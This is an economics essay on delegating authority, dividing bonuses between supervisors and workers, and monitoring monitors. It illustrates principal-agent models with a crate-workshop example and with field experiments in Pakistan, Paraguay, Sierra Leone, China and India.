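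A principal can earn less by hiring through a manager than by having workers bid against each other, even if the manager knows their costs. Suppose either of two workers could do a job worth 1, and each has a private cost between 0 and 1. If the principal has them bid, with a price ceiling of 0.5, she earns 0.42 on average. If she goes through a manager who knows both costs but cannot pay in advance, she earns only 0.38, because she no longer benefits from the competition between the workers, although he gives the job to the one with the lower cost.

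If the job needs both workers, the ranking reverses, and she earns more through the manager (0.07) than directly (0.04). A worker who negotiates for himself ignores the chance that a high price will lose his colleague the job too, while a manager who has to cover both costs takes that into account. Mookherjee and Masatoshi Tsumagari proved a general version of this result in 2004 and found that it still holds under collusion. It fits Chandler's observation that firms give authority mostly to people who coordinate the work of others and do no production themselves.

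### Promises and short messages

Delegation can also help an owner who would not carry out her own threats. Suppose she threatens to dismiss anyone who idles, then catches a very good worker idling. She will be tempted to keep him because his replacement would probably be worse, and good workers know this. In a model by Jacques Crémer, the owner lets a manager decide whom to dismiss, and the manager loses pay if he keeps unproductive workers. Governments follow similar reasoning when they leave monetary policy to an independent central bank.

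Mookherjee objects that the owner has the same reason to forgive the manager. If the manager keeps the good worker, the owner will want to waive the manager's penalty, and neither the manager nor the worker will complain. The argument needs an explanation of why a promise to delegate is easier to keep than a promise to dismiss.

The limits of communication are a stronger reason to delegate. Suppose the right number of crates is anything from 0 to 100, depending on conditions that only the foreman can see, and he can send the owner only one word, "high" or "low". Even if he is honest, she can only order 75 or 25, and she misses the right number by 12.5 crates on average. If the foreman likes a busy workshop and would always make eight crates too many, she should still let him decide, because he would miss by only eight. If he could choose among four words, her average miss would fall to about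 six, and she should make the decision herself.

In *Contract Complexity, Incentives and the Value of Delegation* (1997), Melumad and his colleagues described delegation as a trade-off between a flexibility gain and a control loss. In their models, the conditions that let delegation do as well as central control when communication is unlimited also make it strictly better when messages or contracts have to be short. If the principal cannot monitor what happens between manager and worker, the control loss can exceed the flexibility gain.

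These models allow each person only one message, and the principal either keeps all the decisions or delegates them all. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008) allowed several rounds of messages and let the principal delegate some decisions and keep others. In their model, the principal loses nothing by keeping control of all the contracts, but generally does better if workers talk to one another and make the production decisions themselves. The principal has to be able to check the messages, because pay depends on them. Mookherjee compares this to the typical large Japanese firm, where headquarters employs everyone and teams on the shop floor sort out production problems.

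### Formal and real authority

All of this assumes that whoever has the right to decide actually decides. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who is informed. An owner with formal authority can always overrule her foreman, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same thing, she will approve whatever he recommends.

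In their model, the superior and the subordinate must both put in effort to find out which projects are good, and a superior who knows more discourages the subordinate from looking. Suppose the workshop needs a new layout, and one chosen blindly would probably be a disaster. If either the owner or the foreman studied the matter enough, they could find the foreman's favourite layout, worth $80 to the owner, or her own favourite, worth $100. If the owner never looks into it, the foreman knows that his plan will go through, so he works hard enough to find one 80% of the time, and she gains $64 on average.

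Now suppose she looks into it too, and one time in four she finds her own plan and overrules him. Because his work may now be wasted, he does less of it and finds a plan only 60% of the time. She gains $100 a quarter of the time and $80 in 60% of the remaining cases, or $61 on average. She is worse off than before despite knowing more, even without counting her own effort.

If she gives him formal authority and offers her plan only when he has none, he again finds one 80% of the time, and she gains $69 on average. But he uses his own plan even when hers is better, so the arrangement suits her only if their aims are fairly close. With these numbers, his plan has to be worth at least $57 to her.

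An owner can also give a subordinate real authority while keeping the formal right to decide. One way, according to Aghion and Tirole, is to have too many subordinates to study all their proposals. She then has to accept most proposals, and her subordinates know it. This wide span of control makes it harder to catch people idling, but it can also encourage them to take the initiative. Urgent decisions have a similar effect because she has no time to look into them.

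Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (*Informal Authority in Organizations*, 1999) doubt that a boss can give away formal authority, since she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She can only promise not to, and she will keep that promise only if she would lose more later by breaking it than she would gain today. In the workshop, overruling the foreman when she has the better plan gains her $20 once. If he then stops believing her, each later decision brings her $61 instead of $69. She will keep her word if she expects at least three more decisions like this one and cares about them as much as about today's.

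Some evidence from firms fits the theory. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2018), in *Government Decentralization Under Changing State Capacity*, cite a 2012 study by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, who found that firms delegate more in a region when people in the headquarters' home country consider its people trustworthy. They also cite research by Acemoglu and others on French and British firms, which found more delegation in young firms, in firms close to the technological frontier, and in varied environments, where headquarters presumably finds it harder to learn what is going on. These are correlations that other differences between the firms could explain, but two field experiments provide better evidence.

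### Purchasing officers in Punjab

For *The allocation of authority in organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to shift authority from monitors to 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers buy everyday goods, such as stationery, for public offices. An officer chooses the goods and the seller, but a monitor in the government's accounting office has to approve the paperwork before the government pays. The monitor can ask for more documents or delay approval.

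The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group received more autonomy, through cash for small purchases that needed no prior approval and a fixed list limiting the documents that monitors could demand. Another could earn bonuses for good value, a third received both autonomy and bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality, while the bonuses had little effect on average. Both effects depended on how much monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Autonomy reduced prices more where monitors tended to delay, and the bonuses worked only where they did not.

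A seller who expects a slow monitor to delay his payment for months will probably charge more for a box of paper, and the officer cannot bargain that increase away. A bonus for the officer will not help until someone removes the delay. Where the monitor approves purchases promptly, the price depends mainly on the officer, so it makes sense to reward him, and weakening the monitor would achieve little.

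The monitors were there to stop officers from wasting or stealing public money. The experiment shows that, on average, any extra money officers wasted or took when they had more freedom was less than the monitors' control had been costing. It does not show that the officers were honest. In a district with corrupt officers and a prompt monitor, the same reform could raise prices. A government considering the reform should first check the dates on its approvals, which is easy to do. If most of them fall in the last weeks of the financial year, the monitors are probably adding to costs.

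VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. This seems sensible because a later audit doesn't keep the seller waiting. But the experiment varied only authority and bonuses, so it did not test how strict those audits need to be.

### Choosing whom to monitor in Paraguay

A principal can also delegate decisions about monitoring itself. In 2014, the government of Paraguay had a limited number of GPS-equipped mobile phones for its agricultural extension agents, who drive out to farms to give advice. Each agent serves about 80 farmers, and his supervisor in town cannot see whether he visits them. The phones allowed supervisors to track where their agents went. The government had to decide which agents should get one, and the supervisors presumably knew which agents needed watching.

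Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, tested whether supervisors choose well. An ordinary trial would have ignored supervisors' choices, so the researchers asked the supervisors of 46 larger offices which half of their agents should get phones first if the aim was to increase effort. They then randomly assigned whole offices so that either every agent got a phone, whether or not the supervisor had picked him, or none did. The main comparison covers 94 agents in 33 offices. The researchers measured effort by telephoning farmers and asking whether the agent had visited in the past week.

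Without phones, 27% of farmers had received a visit, and phones raised that share by about six percentage points. Phones did not change how often supervisors visited their own farmers, which suggests that the phones worked through monitoring rather than by making the job easier.

The whole improvement came from the agents whom supervisors had picked. Dal Bó and colleagues report that visits by these agents rose by 15.4 points, while visits by the others fell by a statistically insignificant 3.6 points. In their regression results, however, the gap between the two groups is about 15 points, which would make the increase for the chosen agents closer to 12, though the supervisors had useful knowledge about the agents under either figure.

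The researchers found no sign that supervisors had instead watched their chosen agents more closely to prove themselves right. Chosen agents with phones did not talk to their supervisors more often than other agents did. In a third set of offices, only the chosen agents got phones at first, and they did about as well as chosen agents whose colleagues all had phones.

The value of the supervisors' knowledge depends on how many phones there are, since there is nothing to choose if every agent gets one or none does. The researchers estimated from their results that, with phones for 75% of agents, letting supervisors choose who gets them would raise the overall share of farmers visited by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 if the ministry assigned them at random. The estimated advantage of letting supervisors choose was largest with phones for about half the agents. Beyond roughly three-quarters,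 more phones would reduce the overall share of farmers visited, because some agents apparently work less when tracked.

Most of the supervisors' advantage came from things the ministry could not easily have measured. The researchers estimated that supervisors would have done only slightly better than chance if they had relied solely on each agent's age, sex, marital status, party, distance from farmers, memory and personality. Supervisors also seem to have had motives of their own. They tended to spare older agents from monitoring, although age did not clearly predict how an agent would respond to it. They also tended to spare members of the governing party, which may have been favouritism, but these agents also seemed to respond less to monitoring.

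The ministry could still have done as well without the supervisors. The table compares their choices with three rules that the ministry could have applied from the centre.

| Who gets the phones first | What the ministry has to know | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents picked by supervisors | Nothing | 7.7 points with phones for 75% of agents |
| Agents with the longest drives | Distance to farmers | Better than random choice, worse than supervisors |
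| Agents with the lowest predicted effort | Traits of all agents, and visits for some of them | As good as supervisors or better |
| Agents with the largest predicted response | Traits of all agents, and results of a pilot experiment | 9 points with phones for 70% of agents |

The ministry could outperform the supervisors, despite having less information, because it would use that information for a single purpose. For example, an agent's score on a memory test helped to predict his response to the phone but had little influence on supervisors' choices.

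However, these estimates overstate how well the ministry would do. The researchers derived and tested the prediction rules on the same agents, so the rules partly fit the quirks of those 94 people. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that a real ministry would have to run a pilot on a small group and apply the results to everyone else, and that their estimates leave out the resulting errors. With so few agents and eight traits, those errors could be large enough to eliminate an advantage of a point or so. The supervisors' choices don't have this problem because the supervisors made them before anyone had a phone.

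An experiment with pollution inspectors in Gujarat, India, is another reason for caution about central rules. As Dal Bó and colleagues summarise it, Duflo and others (2018) randomly assigned extra inspections to some factories and let the inspectors decide when to visit the rest. The extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution. The inspectors had already been using their discretion to visit the factories that showed signs of the worst pollution, and only extreme violations carried heavy penalties.

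## Dividing performance pay between supervisors and workers

The bonuses that Bandiera and colleagues tested in Punjab worked only where the monitor was prompt, so an owner planning bonuses has to consider both the worker and the foreman. She can reward either or both, and she can set the worker's bonus by formula or let the foreman decide it.

### When the split makes no difference

Suppose the owner of the crate workshop offers a bonus of $2 for every crate above the usual number. The worker can make six extra crates with a special effort that costs him $10. The foreman makes no crates himself, but if he first puts $10 worth of effort into sorting timber and teaching a quicker method, the worker's special effort produces 16 extra crates instead of six.

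If the worker gets the whole bonus, he earns $12 for six crates and makes the effort, but the foreman has no reason to help. If the foreman gets it all, the worker has no reason to try, and there are no extra crates. If each gets $1 a crate, a worker whose foreman helps can earn $16, so he makes the effort. The foreman expects this, so he helps and earns $16 too.

If the two men could share money freely, the owner would not need to choose so carefully. Together they can earn $32 for $20 worth of effort, which is much better than the worker can do alone. Whoever gets the bonus will therefore promise the other man a share. Her choice then affects how much each man takes home, but they will make 16 extra crates either way. Economists call this view Coasian, after Ronald Coase, who studied what happens when people can bargain without cost.

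The split matters when the worker doubts that the foreman will keep such a promise, or when both think the payment improper. The best split then depends on how much the foreman's effort adds to the value of the worker's effort. If the foreman's help added only two crates instead of ten, an equal split would be a mistake, because at $1 a crate the worker could earn at most $8, less than his effort costs him. The table shows the number of extra crates in each case.

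| Who gets the $2 | They share freely | They cannot share | They cannot share, and help adds only two crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Foreman | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Half each | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2022), in *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, built both forces into a model of health workers who visit households. The number of visits is

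αe₁ + γe₁e₂,

where e₁ is the worker's effort and e₂ is the supervisor's. A supervisor cannot produce visits alone, but if γ is above zero, each person's effort makes the other's more productive. Giving the worker $1 costs the supervisor z dollars. If z is below 1, because a supervisor who knows the worker well can motivate him more cheaply than the principal can, it may be best to pay the supervisor everything and let him share it. If z is above 1 and γ is close to zero, the worker should get everything. The principal should pay both when z is above 1 and γ is large.

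### Health workers in Sierra Leone

Deserranno and colleagues tested these ideas with Sierra Leone's health ministry. In its community health programme, a part-time worker in each village visits pregnant women and families with small children. The workers give check-ups, treat mild malaria and diarrhoea, and refer serious cases to a clinic. Most had no medical experience when they joined, and neighbours who know them as farmers or shopkeepers may doubt their advice. Each supervisor trains about eight workers but does not hire, fire or promote anyone. Supervisors also accompany workers on some visits, which helps to win the neighbours' trust.

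The experiment covered 372 supervisors, each with a separate health unit, and 2,970 workers. From May 2018 to August 2019, three-quarters of the units received a bonus of 2,000 leones (about $0.25) for each visit a worker reported by text message, and the other units received none. The bonus was in addition to monthly allowances of about $18 for workers and $29 for supervisors. The researchers randomly decided whether the worker got the bonus, the supervisor got it, or each got half.

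To deter workers from inventing visits, the researchers checked a quarter of the reports with the households. Because workers left many real visits unreported, the researchers measured results with a survey instead of the reports, asking a random sample of households how many visits they had received in roughly the past six months.

| Who got the bonus | Visits per household | Gain over no bonus | Share of visits reported | Extra visits for every 2,000 leones spent |
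|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | – | 23% | – |
| Worker | 7.4 | 2.1 | 90% | 2.2 |
| Supervisor | 7.4 | 2.1 | 41% | 3.2 |
| Half each | 8.7 | 3.4 | 51% | 5.4 |

The gain in visits from equal sharing was 61% larger than the gain from paying only one side. The total number of visits was only 17% higher than under the one-sided schemes, although the abstract of the journal version, *The Allocation of Incentives in Multilayered Organizations* (2025), describes the difference as a 61% rise in visits.

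That is still a large improvement for a change that left the payment per visit the same. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked social scientists to predict which scheme would work best. About half chose paying the worker, only a quarter chose sharing, and 3% chose paying the supervisor.

Workers in the shared scheme did not shorten visits or neglect poorer households to increase their number of visits. According to J-PAL's *Pay for Performance Incentives for Healthcare Workers and Their Supervisors*, a summary by a research network that helped to fund the study, the share of women who had at least four check-ups before giving birth rose by 5.8 percentage points, from 75% without bonuses. Fewer households reported that a small child had recently had a fever. Diarrhoea, coughs and deaths among children under five did not change significantly, though the experiment was probably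 too short to show an effect on deaths. Clinic records suggest that more births took place in clinics and more infants were fully vaccinated, but these estimates are less precise.

Equal sharing also produced the most extra visits for the money, partly because workers left so much of the incentive money unclaimed. Phone coverage was poor, and many workers did not think 1,000 leones was worth the trouble of reporting a visit. If they had reported every visit, the 5.4 extra visits in the table would have fallen to about 2.7. By the same rough calculation, paying only the worker would have produced about 2.0, so sharing would still have produced more visits for the money, but by a much smaller margin.

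### Why supervisors kept the money

Supervisors who got 1,000 leones a visit helped their workers as much as those who got 2,000. In both groups, the share of households that had seen a supervisor accompany the worker rose by about six percentage points, from about 16%. A likely reason is that supervisors gain more from helping when the worker also has a reason to use the help. The results by experience fit this explanation. Splitting the payment had nearly twice the effect of giving it all to one side among workers with less than four years' experience, who presumably needed the most help, but was only slightly better among more experienced workers.

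The researchers told supervisors that they could pass on some of their bonus to encourage workers. Where supervisors got the whole bonus, only 19% passed any of it on, and the average worker received about 700 leones a month, roughly 3% of what the supervisor earned from that worker's visits. In a later survey, 75% of supervisors said paying workers for more visits was inappropriate, and 55% said workers would not trust them to pay.

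Greed does not seem to explain this. When the researchers asked supervisors how to divide a future bonus, with a small chance that their choice would take effect, nearly two-thirds chose an equal split. A supervisor who could share freely would not need to give up control of the money, because he could take all of it and hand over half himself.

However, the experiment's rules made sharing harder. The researchers did not tell supervisors how many visits each worker had reported, or tell workers about the supervisors' bonuses. Without a count, a supervisor could hardly pay by the visit, and few workers knew there was a bonus to ask about. No supervisor gave reporting problems as a reason for not sharing, so the secrecy may not have mattered much. Still, supervisors might share more of their bonuses in an organisation that published the figures.

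Deserranno and colleagues used the results to estimate their model. They found that the obstacles to sharing more than tripled the cost to a supervisor of passing money on, and that the best split would give the worker 56% of the bonus. This estimate is sensitive to γ, which measures how much the supervisor's help matters. If γ were 10% lower, the worker should get about 80%, and if it were higher, the supervisor should get the larger share. When the total bonus is small, more of it should go to the worker, because supervisors find extra effort more burdensome and a small sum will not motivate them.

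The model matches the average results of the four groups, but the researchers could not observe workers' effort directly. The 56% figure is therefore better evidence for paying both the supervisor and the worker than for any exact percentage. The supervisors in the study were also mainly trainers. Where a supervisor only inspects, most of the bonus should probably go to the workers.

### A formula or the supervisor's judgement

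The bonus in Sierra Leone followed a formula. Formulas suit work that someone can count, but an owner who pays by the crate may get crates with too few nails. The foreman can see the nails, so if he sets the bonus he can reward careful work, but he can also use it to reward his friends.

Favouritism discourages the favourite as well as his rival. Suppose two workers compete for a daily bonus of $20, and a day's hard work costs each of them $6. If only one works hard, a fair foreman gives him the bonus, and otherwise he tosses a coin. Hard work then raises a worker's chance of the bonus by 50 percentage points, whatever the other does, which is worth $10, so both work hard. Now suppose one of the workers is the foreman's friend, and on half the days the foreman gives him the bonus regardless of who worked hard. Hard work is now worth only $5 to either worker, so neither works hard, and the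 friend still gets the bonus three days in four.

A foreman may also be too generous to everyone, because the money is not his. He faces a similar temptation when he can waive a penalty.

In some workplaces, performance pay based on a manager's judgement works as well as pay based on a formula. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* describes a trial in 234 private schools in Pakistan that compared an equal raise for every teacher with raises based on either a manager's judgement or a formula. Both kinds of performance-based raise increased test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *Subjective versus Objective Incentives Teacher Productivity* (2022), enough to move an average pupil ahead of about four more pupils in every hundred. The managers were mostly principals and vice-principals, who spent about a third of their time managing staff, so they presumably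 knew their teachers well.

Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2026), in *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, tested a third possibility, which was to let supervisors decide but keep an eye on them. They worked with the agricultural extension department of Punjab, Pakistan, whose agents advise farmers individually and in group trainings. Supervisors schedule the trainings. The experiment covered 131 tehsils, or subdistricts, and compared three bonus schemes:

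- A formula set each agent's bonus from the activities he logged on a smartphone.
- The supervisor could see the same data but set the bonus as he liked.
- The supervisor set the bonus, and his superiors received a monthly report on his tehsil.

A fourth group of tehsils had no bonuses. According to an earlier draft, *Incentivizing Frontline Workers and their Supervisors* by Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2024), an agent could earn a bonus of 7%, 14% or 22% of his monthly salary, or nothing. The monthly report covered the agents' work and the supervisor's own, including whether he had scheduled trainings and dealt with requests for leave. The report had no direct effect on the supervisor's pay, but he could hope that a good one would help his career.

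The table shows that draft's results, with the extra activity measured per agent against tehsils without bonuses.

| Monthly result | Formula | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides, with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra village visits | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra farmer visits | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Extra group trainings | No clear effect | No clear effect | Nearly 2 |
| Average bonus, in rupees | 2,642 | 4,845 | 4,994 |

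The formula produced by far the most visits and paid only about half as much in bonuses. But it rewarded a second visit to the same farmer as much as a first visit to a new one, so agents made many repeat visits. The researchers telephoned farmers not named in the agents' logs and found a clear improvement in access to the service only where supervisors set the bonuses. Average meeting length increased under all three schemes, so agents did not rush their meetings to fit in more visits.

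Oversight mainly changed what supervisors did. They assigned their agents about 16% more trainings than supervisors in tehsils without bonuses did, and the trainings reached more villages. Supervisors perhaps responded this way because the monthly report counted scheduled trainings. In effect, the department had also put them on an incentive formula, with their superiors' good opinion as the reward.

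Oversight also reduced favouritism. When supervisors decided without it, agents from the supervisor's own caste group tended to get larger bonuses than their record and qualifications would explain. With oversight, caste mattered significantly less, while the agent's completed training and knowledge mattered more. Because the researchers assigned oversight at random, the weaker link between caste and bonuses is good evidence that supervisors behaved differently when their superiors were watching, even though the link itself could have other causes.

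The effect on harvests is less certain. Genicot and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that oversight raised yields among marginalised farmers, but in their 2024 draft they found no significant change in wheat yields overall. Both findings could be correct, since better access should most help the farmers whom agents used to ignore. However, a result for one group of farmers is more likely to be due to chance, especially if the researchers did not single out that group in advance. *Carrots or Sticks* (Genicot and Mansuri 2017), the trial's public registration, lists yields among the main outcomes but does not mention marginalised farmers.

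The registration also included a practical test of whether oversight improves results enough to pay for itself. Reports drawn from data the department already collects should cost little once they become routine.

### Working for the evaluator

Workers can try to befriend the foreman. Economists call such efforts influence activities, and in 1988 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts distinguished two kinds. Productive influence activities are real work that the worker chooses because the evaluator will notice or value it. Unproductive ones, such as flattery and personal favours, do nothing for the organisation.

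The Chinese officials who worked with de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) on *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* worried about both kinds. The study covered 3,785 college graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Each had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, who both assigned work. Only one of them evaluated the employee, and his opinion influenced whether she got a permanent post. Employees usually knew which supervisor was the evaluator, and some reportedly made his tea or collected his children from school.

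The researchers chose the evaluator at random. At the start of the evaluation period, they told two-thirds of the employees who it would be and told the rest that they would find out only at the end. They did not tell the supervisors.

Uncertainty about which supervisor will evaluate an employee reduces her return on influence activities but not on ordinary work. Suppose an hour of ordinary work raises both supervisors' opinion of her by three points, while an hour on one supervisor's pet project raises his opinion by four and does not affect the other's. If she knows that he will evaluate her, she does better to work on his project. If each supervisor is equally likely to evaluate her, the pet project is worth only two points on average, and she does better with ordinary work.

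When employees knew which supervisor was their evaluator, he rated them 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other supervisor did. The evaluator was chosen at random, so the gap must have come from something that happened afterwards. The gap disappeared when employees did not know who their evaluator was. Employees who knew also put more effort into the tasks their evaluator assigned. The evidence of flattery and favours is only suggestive, because people hide such things.

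Employees who did not know their evaluator seem to have done better work. Colleagues, who had no say in promotions, rated them 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference about as large as that between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The supervisor who was not evaluating them also rated them higher, and the evaluator's ratings hardly changed. They earned 2.3% more, apparently through bonuses such as those for attendance and overtime. Among nurses the difference was about 6%, equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts a month, though that comparison covers only 193 people and is less certain.

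About a quarter of the employees left the study early, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs. De Janvry and colleagues found that this was no more common in one group than in the other, so it probably does not explain the results.

Like Ortner and Chassang's random premiums, the method works by keeping the worker unsure whom to win over. It needs at least two possible evaluators who both see the ordinary work. In a workshop with a single foreman, the owner herself would sometimes have to judge the worker, without announcing when.

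Letting colleagues instead of managers decide who gets an award may only change whom a worker tries to please. Kala and McKelway (2026), in *Power to the Personnel?*, compared awards that managers gave with awards that workers voted on. Winners in both cases stood out for attendance, but the managers' winners also stood out for productivity and the workers' winners for sociability. The workers' winners were also more likely to share the reward with colleagues in exchange for votes. But workers talked to one another less about work when managers gave the awards.

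### Signs of a bad split

An idle supervisor is hard to spot from output alone, because good workers can make up for him. The owner can learn more by checking the tasks that only the supervisor can do. In Sierra Leone, households could say whether they had ever seen the supervisor, and in Punjab the department's records showed that about 60% of field assistants in tehsils without bonuses were assigned no training in a typical month. If workers get the whole bonus and new recruits struggle while experienced workers do well, the supervisor probably needs a larger share. If he has started paying workers out of his own bonus, their share is probably too small.

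The owner should compare bonuses with records of the work, and suspect favouritism if the foreman's relatives or old friends keep getting more than others with similar records. She should also look at who gets his help. *Incentives for Managers and Inequality Among Workers* describes an experiment in which a firm began to pay managers according to the average productivity of the workers below them, and notes that such pay can change the spread of productivity among workers as well as the average. A foreman paid this way may find it easiest to raise the average by spending all his time with his best worker.

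The owner can check whether a worker is directing his effort at the evaluator by asking for a second rating from someone who sees the same work but has no say in the bonus. A gap between the two ratings does not prove it alone, because most foremen, unlike the Chinese evaluators, are not chosen by lottery, and the one who knows the worker best may have good reasons to rate him higher. But if the gap closes once the owner stops announcing who will do the rating, the worker had probably been trying to please the evaluator.

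## Checking the people who check

An owner who doubts her foreman's reports can hire an inspector to check them. But the inspector may also be lazy or take bribes, so he seems to need an inspector too, and so on without end. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes how this regress arises. A supervisor turns down bribes because somebody may catch him. If nobody checks the last supervisor in the chain, he takes bribes, and the supervisor before him then has nothing to fear.

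Adding more monitors to the chain does not help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, assumes that the monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a private deal to avoid a punishment. He concludes that, unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited, "no one" guards the guardians. An owner who wants to avoid an endless chain of monitors therefore has to change what her monitors gain from honesty, or whom they can make deals with.

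### Giving the monitor the profits

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered a team whose members all prefer to leave the hard work to the others, so somebody has to watch them. They proposed that the watcher keep whatever is left after wages are paid. His own laziness then costs him money, so nobody has to watch him.

In the workshop, this would mean selling the business to the foreman, who may not have the savings or want to take the risk. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) makes a different objection, that the monitor now pays the wages himself. Suppose the worker gets $20 only if the foreman agrees that he worked. A foreman who keeps the profit can wait until the crates are finished, call the worker idle and save the $20. The worker expects this, so he doesn't try. Rahman's argument assumes that the two will not meet again, and a foreman who needs the same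 worker tomorrow would probably behave better. But the solution is no use to a health service or an environmental regulator, which has no profits to give away.

### Hiring a second auditor

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a firm whose shareholders can use two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The best contract may include random external audits.

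The workshop example shows why occasional visits can be enough. On a day with clean timber, the foreman's silence is worth $40 to the worker. Suppose an honest outside inspector comes on one in five of the days when the foreman reports knotty timber, and being caught in a lie would harm the foreman by the equivalent of $160, mostly through his reputation. The foreman's expected loss from lying is then $32. The worker won't offer more than $32 for the lie, because one time in five he would pay the bribe and still lose his $40, so the two have nothing to gain from a deal. If the inspector charges $60 a visit and the timber is knotty half the time, the visits cost the owner an average of $6 a day. An honest foreman saves her $20 a day, which leaves $14 to pay him with. If she had instead outbid the worker by rewarding the foreman for evidence, the rewards would have used up the whole $20.

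Making the worker's punishment harsher as well can backfire. If the owner adds a $60 fine to the $40 that the worker already stands to lose, the worker will pay up to $100 to hide the evidence, and the owner has to raise any reward meant to outbid him. Kofman and Lawarrée found that, for this reason, the strongest possible deterrence is not the best policy, even when audits are free.

The owner also has to go through with the audits. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit to them in advance, and found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when the penalties for fraud are very stiff.

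If a model assumes an external auditor who never colludes, nobody needs to check the auditor. In their 1996 paper, Kofman and Lawarrée dropped that assumption and had two corruptible supervisors check each other. Each sees the truth and has evidence for it. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the one who lied.

With $40 at stake, the worker can offer each supervisor at most $20. Suppose the reward is $25 and the punishment is equivalent to losing $30. The table shows what one supervisor gets, apart from his salary.

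| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the truth | $0 | $25 |
| He lies | −$10 | $20 |

Each supervisor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does, so both tell it and the owner never has to pay the $25. Her only extra expense is a second salary. But the arrangement works only if the two supervisors can't talk to each other, and they are more likely to collude if they work together repeatedly.

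To save on salaries, the owner might send the second supervisor only occasionally and make the punishment harsher to compensate. Kofman and Lawarrée found that this isn't enough if the reward cannot exceed the worker's $40. (With a larger reward, the worker and a supervisor could profit by staging an exposure.) When both supervisors know who comes first, the first can sell his silence cheaply because he knows the worker will buy off the second too. The owner can prevent this by sometimes telling the second supervisor that he is second, without letting the worker or the first supervisor know. A supervisor who knows he is second is sure to get the reward for exposing the worker, so he won't stay quiet for less. The worker cannot tell whether he is dealing with such a supervisor, and paying that much every time would leave him with nothing, so he offers less, and sooner or later an informed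 supervisor exposes him.

### Arranging violations in secret

Rahman begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who wants Bob to check the till against the bills every night. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he reports one without counting, and if she pays a bonus for reporting none, he reports none without counting. Rahman proposes that Ann secretly take money from the till on some nights. She then pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to know which report will earn him his wage.

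The same test works on the foreman. Suppose checking on the worker takes effort that the foreman values at $5 a day. On one day in ten, the owner secretly tells the worker to idle, and she pays the foreman $50 if he reports that the worker idled. On the other days, she pays him $5.56 if he reports that the worker worked. She pays him nothing for a wrong report.

A foreman who checks every day earns an average of $10 a day, or $5 after subtracting $5 for his effort. If he stays in the tool shed and always reports work, he collects $5.56 on nine days in ten, which also averages $5 a day. If he always reports idleness, he collects $50 on one day in ten, which again averages $5. Slightly higher payments for correct reports make checking his best choice.

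If the owner tests less often, she has to pay more for each test that the foreman catches. In the table, an idle day is assumed to cost her $30 in lost crates, net of the wage she saves.

| How often she tests | Pay for catching a test | Pay for a correct report on other days | Foreman's average pay | Average loss of output | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 2 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $15 | $25 |
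| 1 day in 10 | $50 | $5.56 | $10 | $3 | $13 |
| 1 day in 100 | $500 | $5.05 | $10 | $0.30 | $10.30 |

Rare tests are cheapest in theory, but the foreman has to believe that she will pay him the $500. Perhaps she should leave a sealed note of each test with somebody he trusts, so she cannot deny having arranged it. Half of his $10 is rent, which she has to pay to make him care about the right answer.

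A foreman who finds the worker idle can't tell whether it is a test. Under this scheme he earns nothing for catching a genuine shirker, but he will still report what he saw because it might be a test. With tests on one day in ten, the payment for catching one is nine times the ordinary payment, so he can expect to earn more by reporting idleness.

The regress ends here because, on the days that matter, the owner already knows what the monitor should report. Rahman also proves that the owner needn't detect every shortcut a monitor might take. If a shortcut leaves the monitor's reports exactly as accurate as before, whatever the worker does, the monitor still catches idle workers just as well.

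Collusion is the main weakness, as Rahman acknowledges. The worker knows his instructions, so he can tell the foreman each morning what to report, and both can rest. The owner can avoid this by arranging the test without the worker. She might slip a badly nailed crate into the stack, which would also cost her much less than a day's output. The fault has to look real, or the foreman will learn to look only for planted ones.

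Rahman found similar tests in many places. American airport security projects images of bombs onto screeners' monitors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. These examples show that such tests are practical, but not how much they improve the work of the people tested.

### Nurses in Udaipur

All these solutions assume that the principal will reward and punish as she promised. This assumption failed in Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where the monitors did their job but the officials above the nurses did not.

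A survey in 2002–03 had found the district's rural health centres closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse was absent. Seva Mandir, a local non-governmental organisation, agreed with the government to monitor nurses at 49 randomly chosen centres, with 51 others for comparison. At centres with one nurse, Seva Mandir monitored her on Mondays, when the district required every nurse to be at her centre. At centres with two, it monitored the nurse on a yearly contract, three days a week. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes the results.

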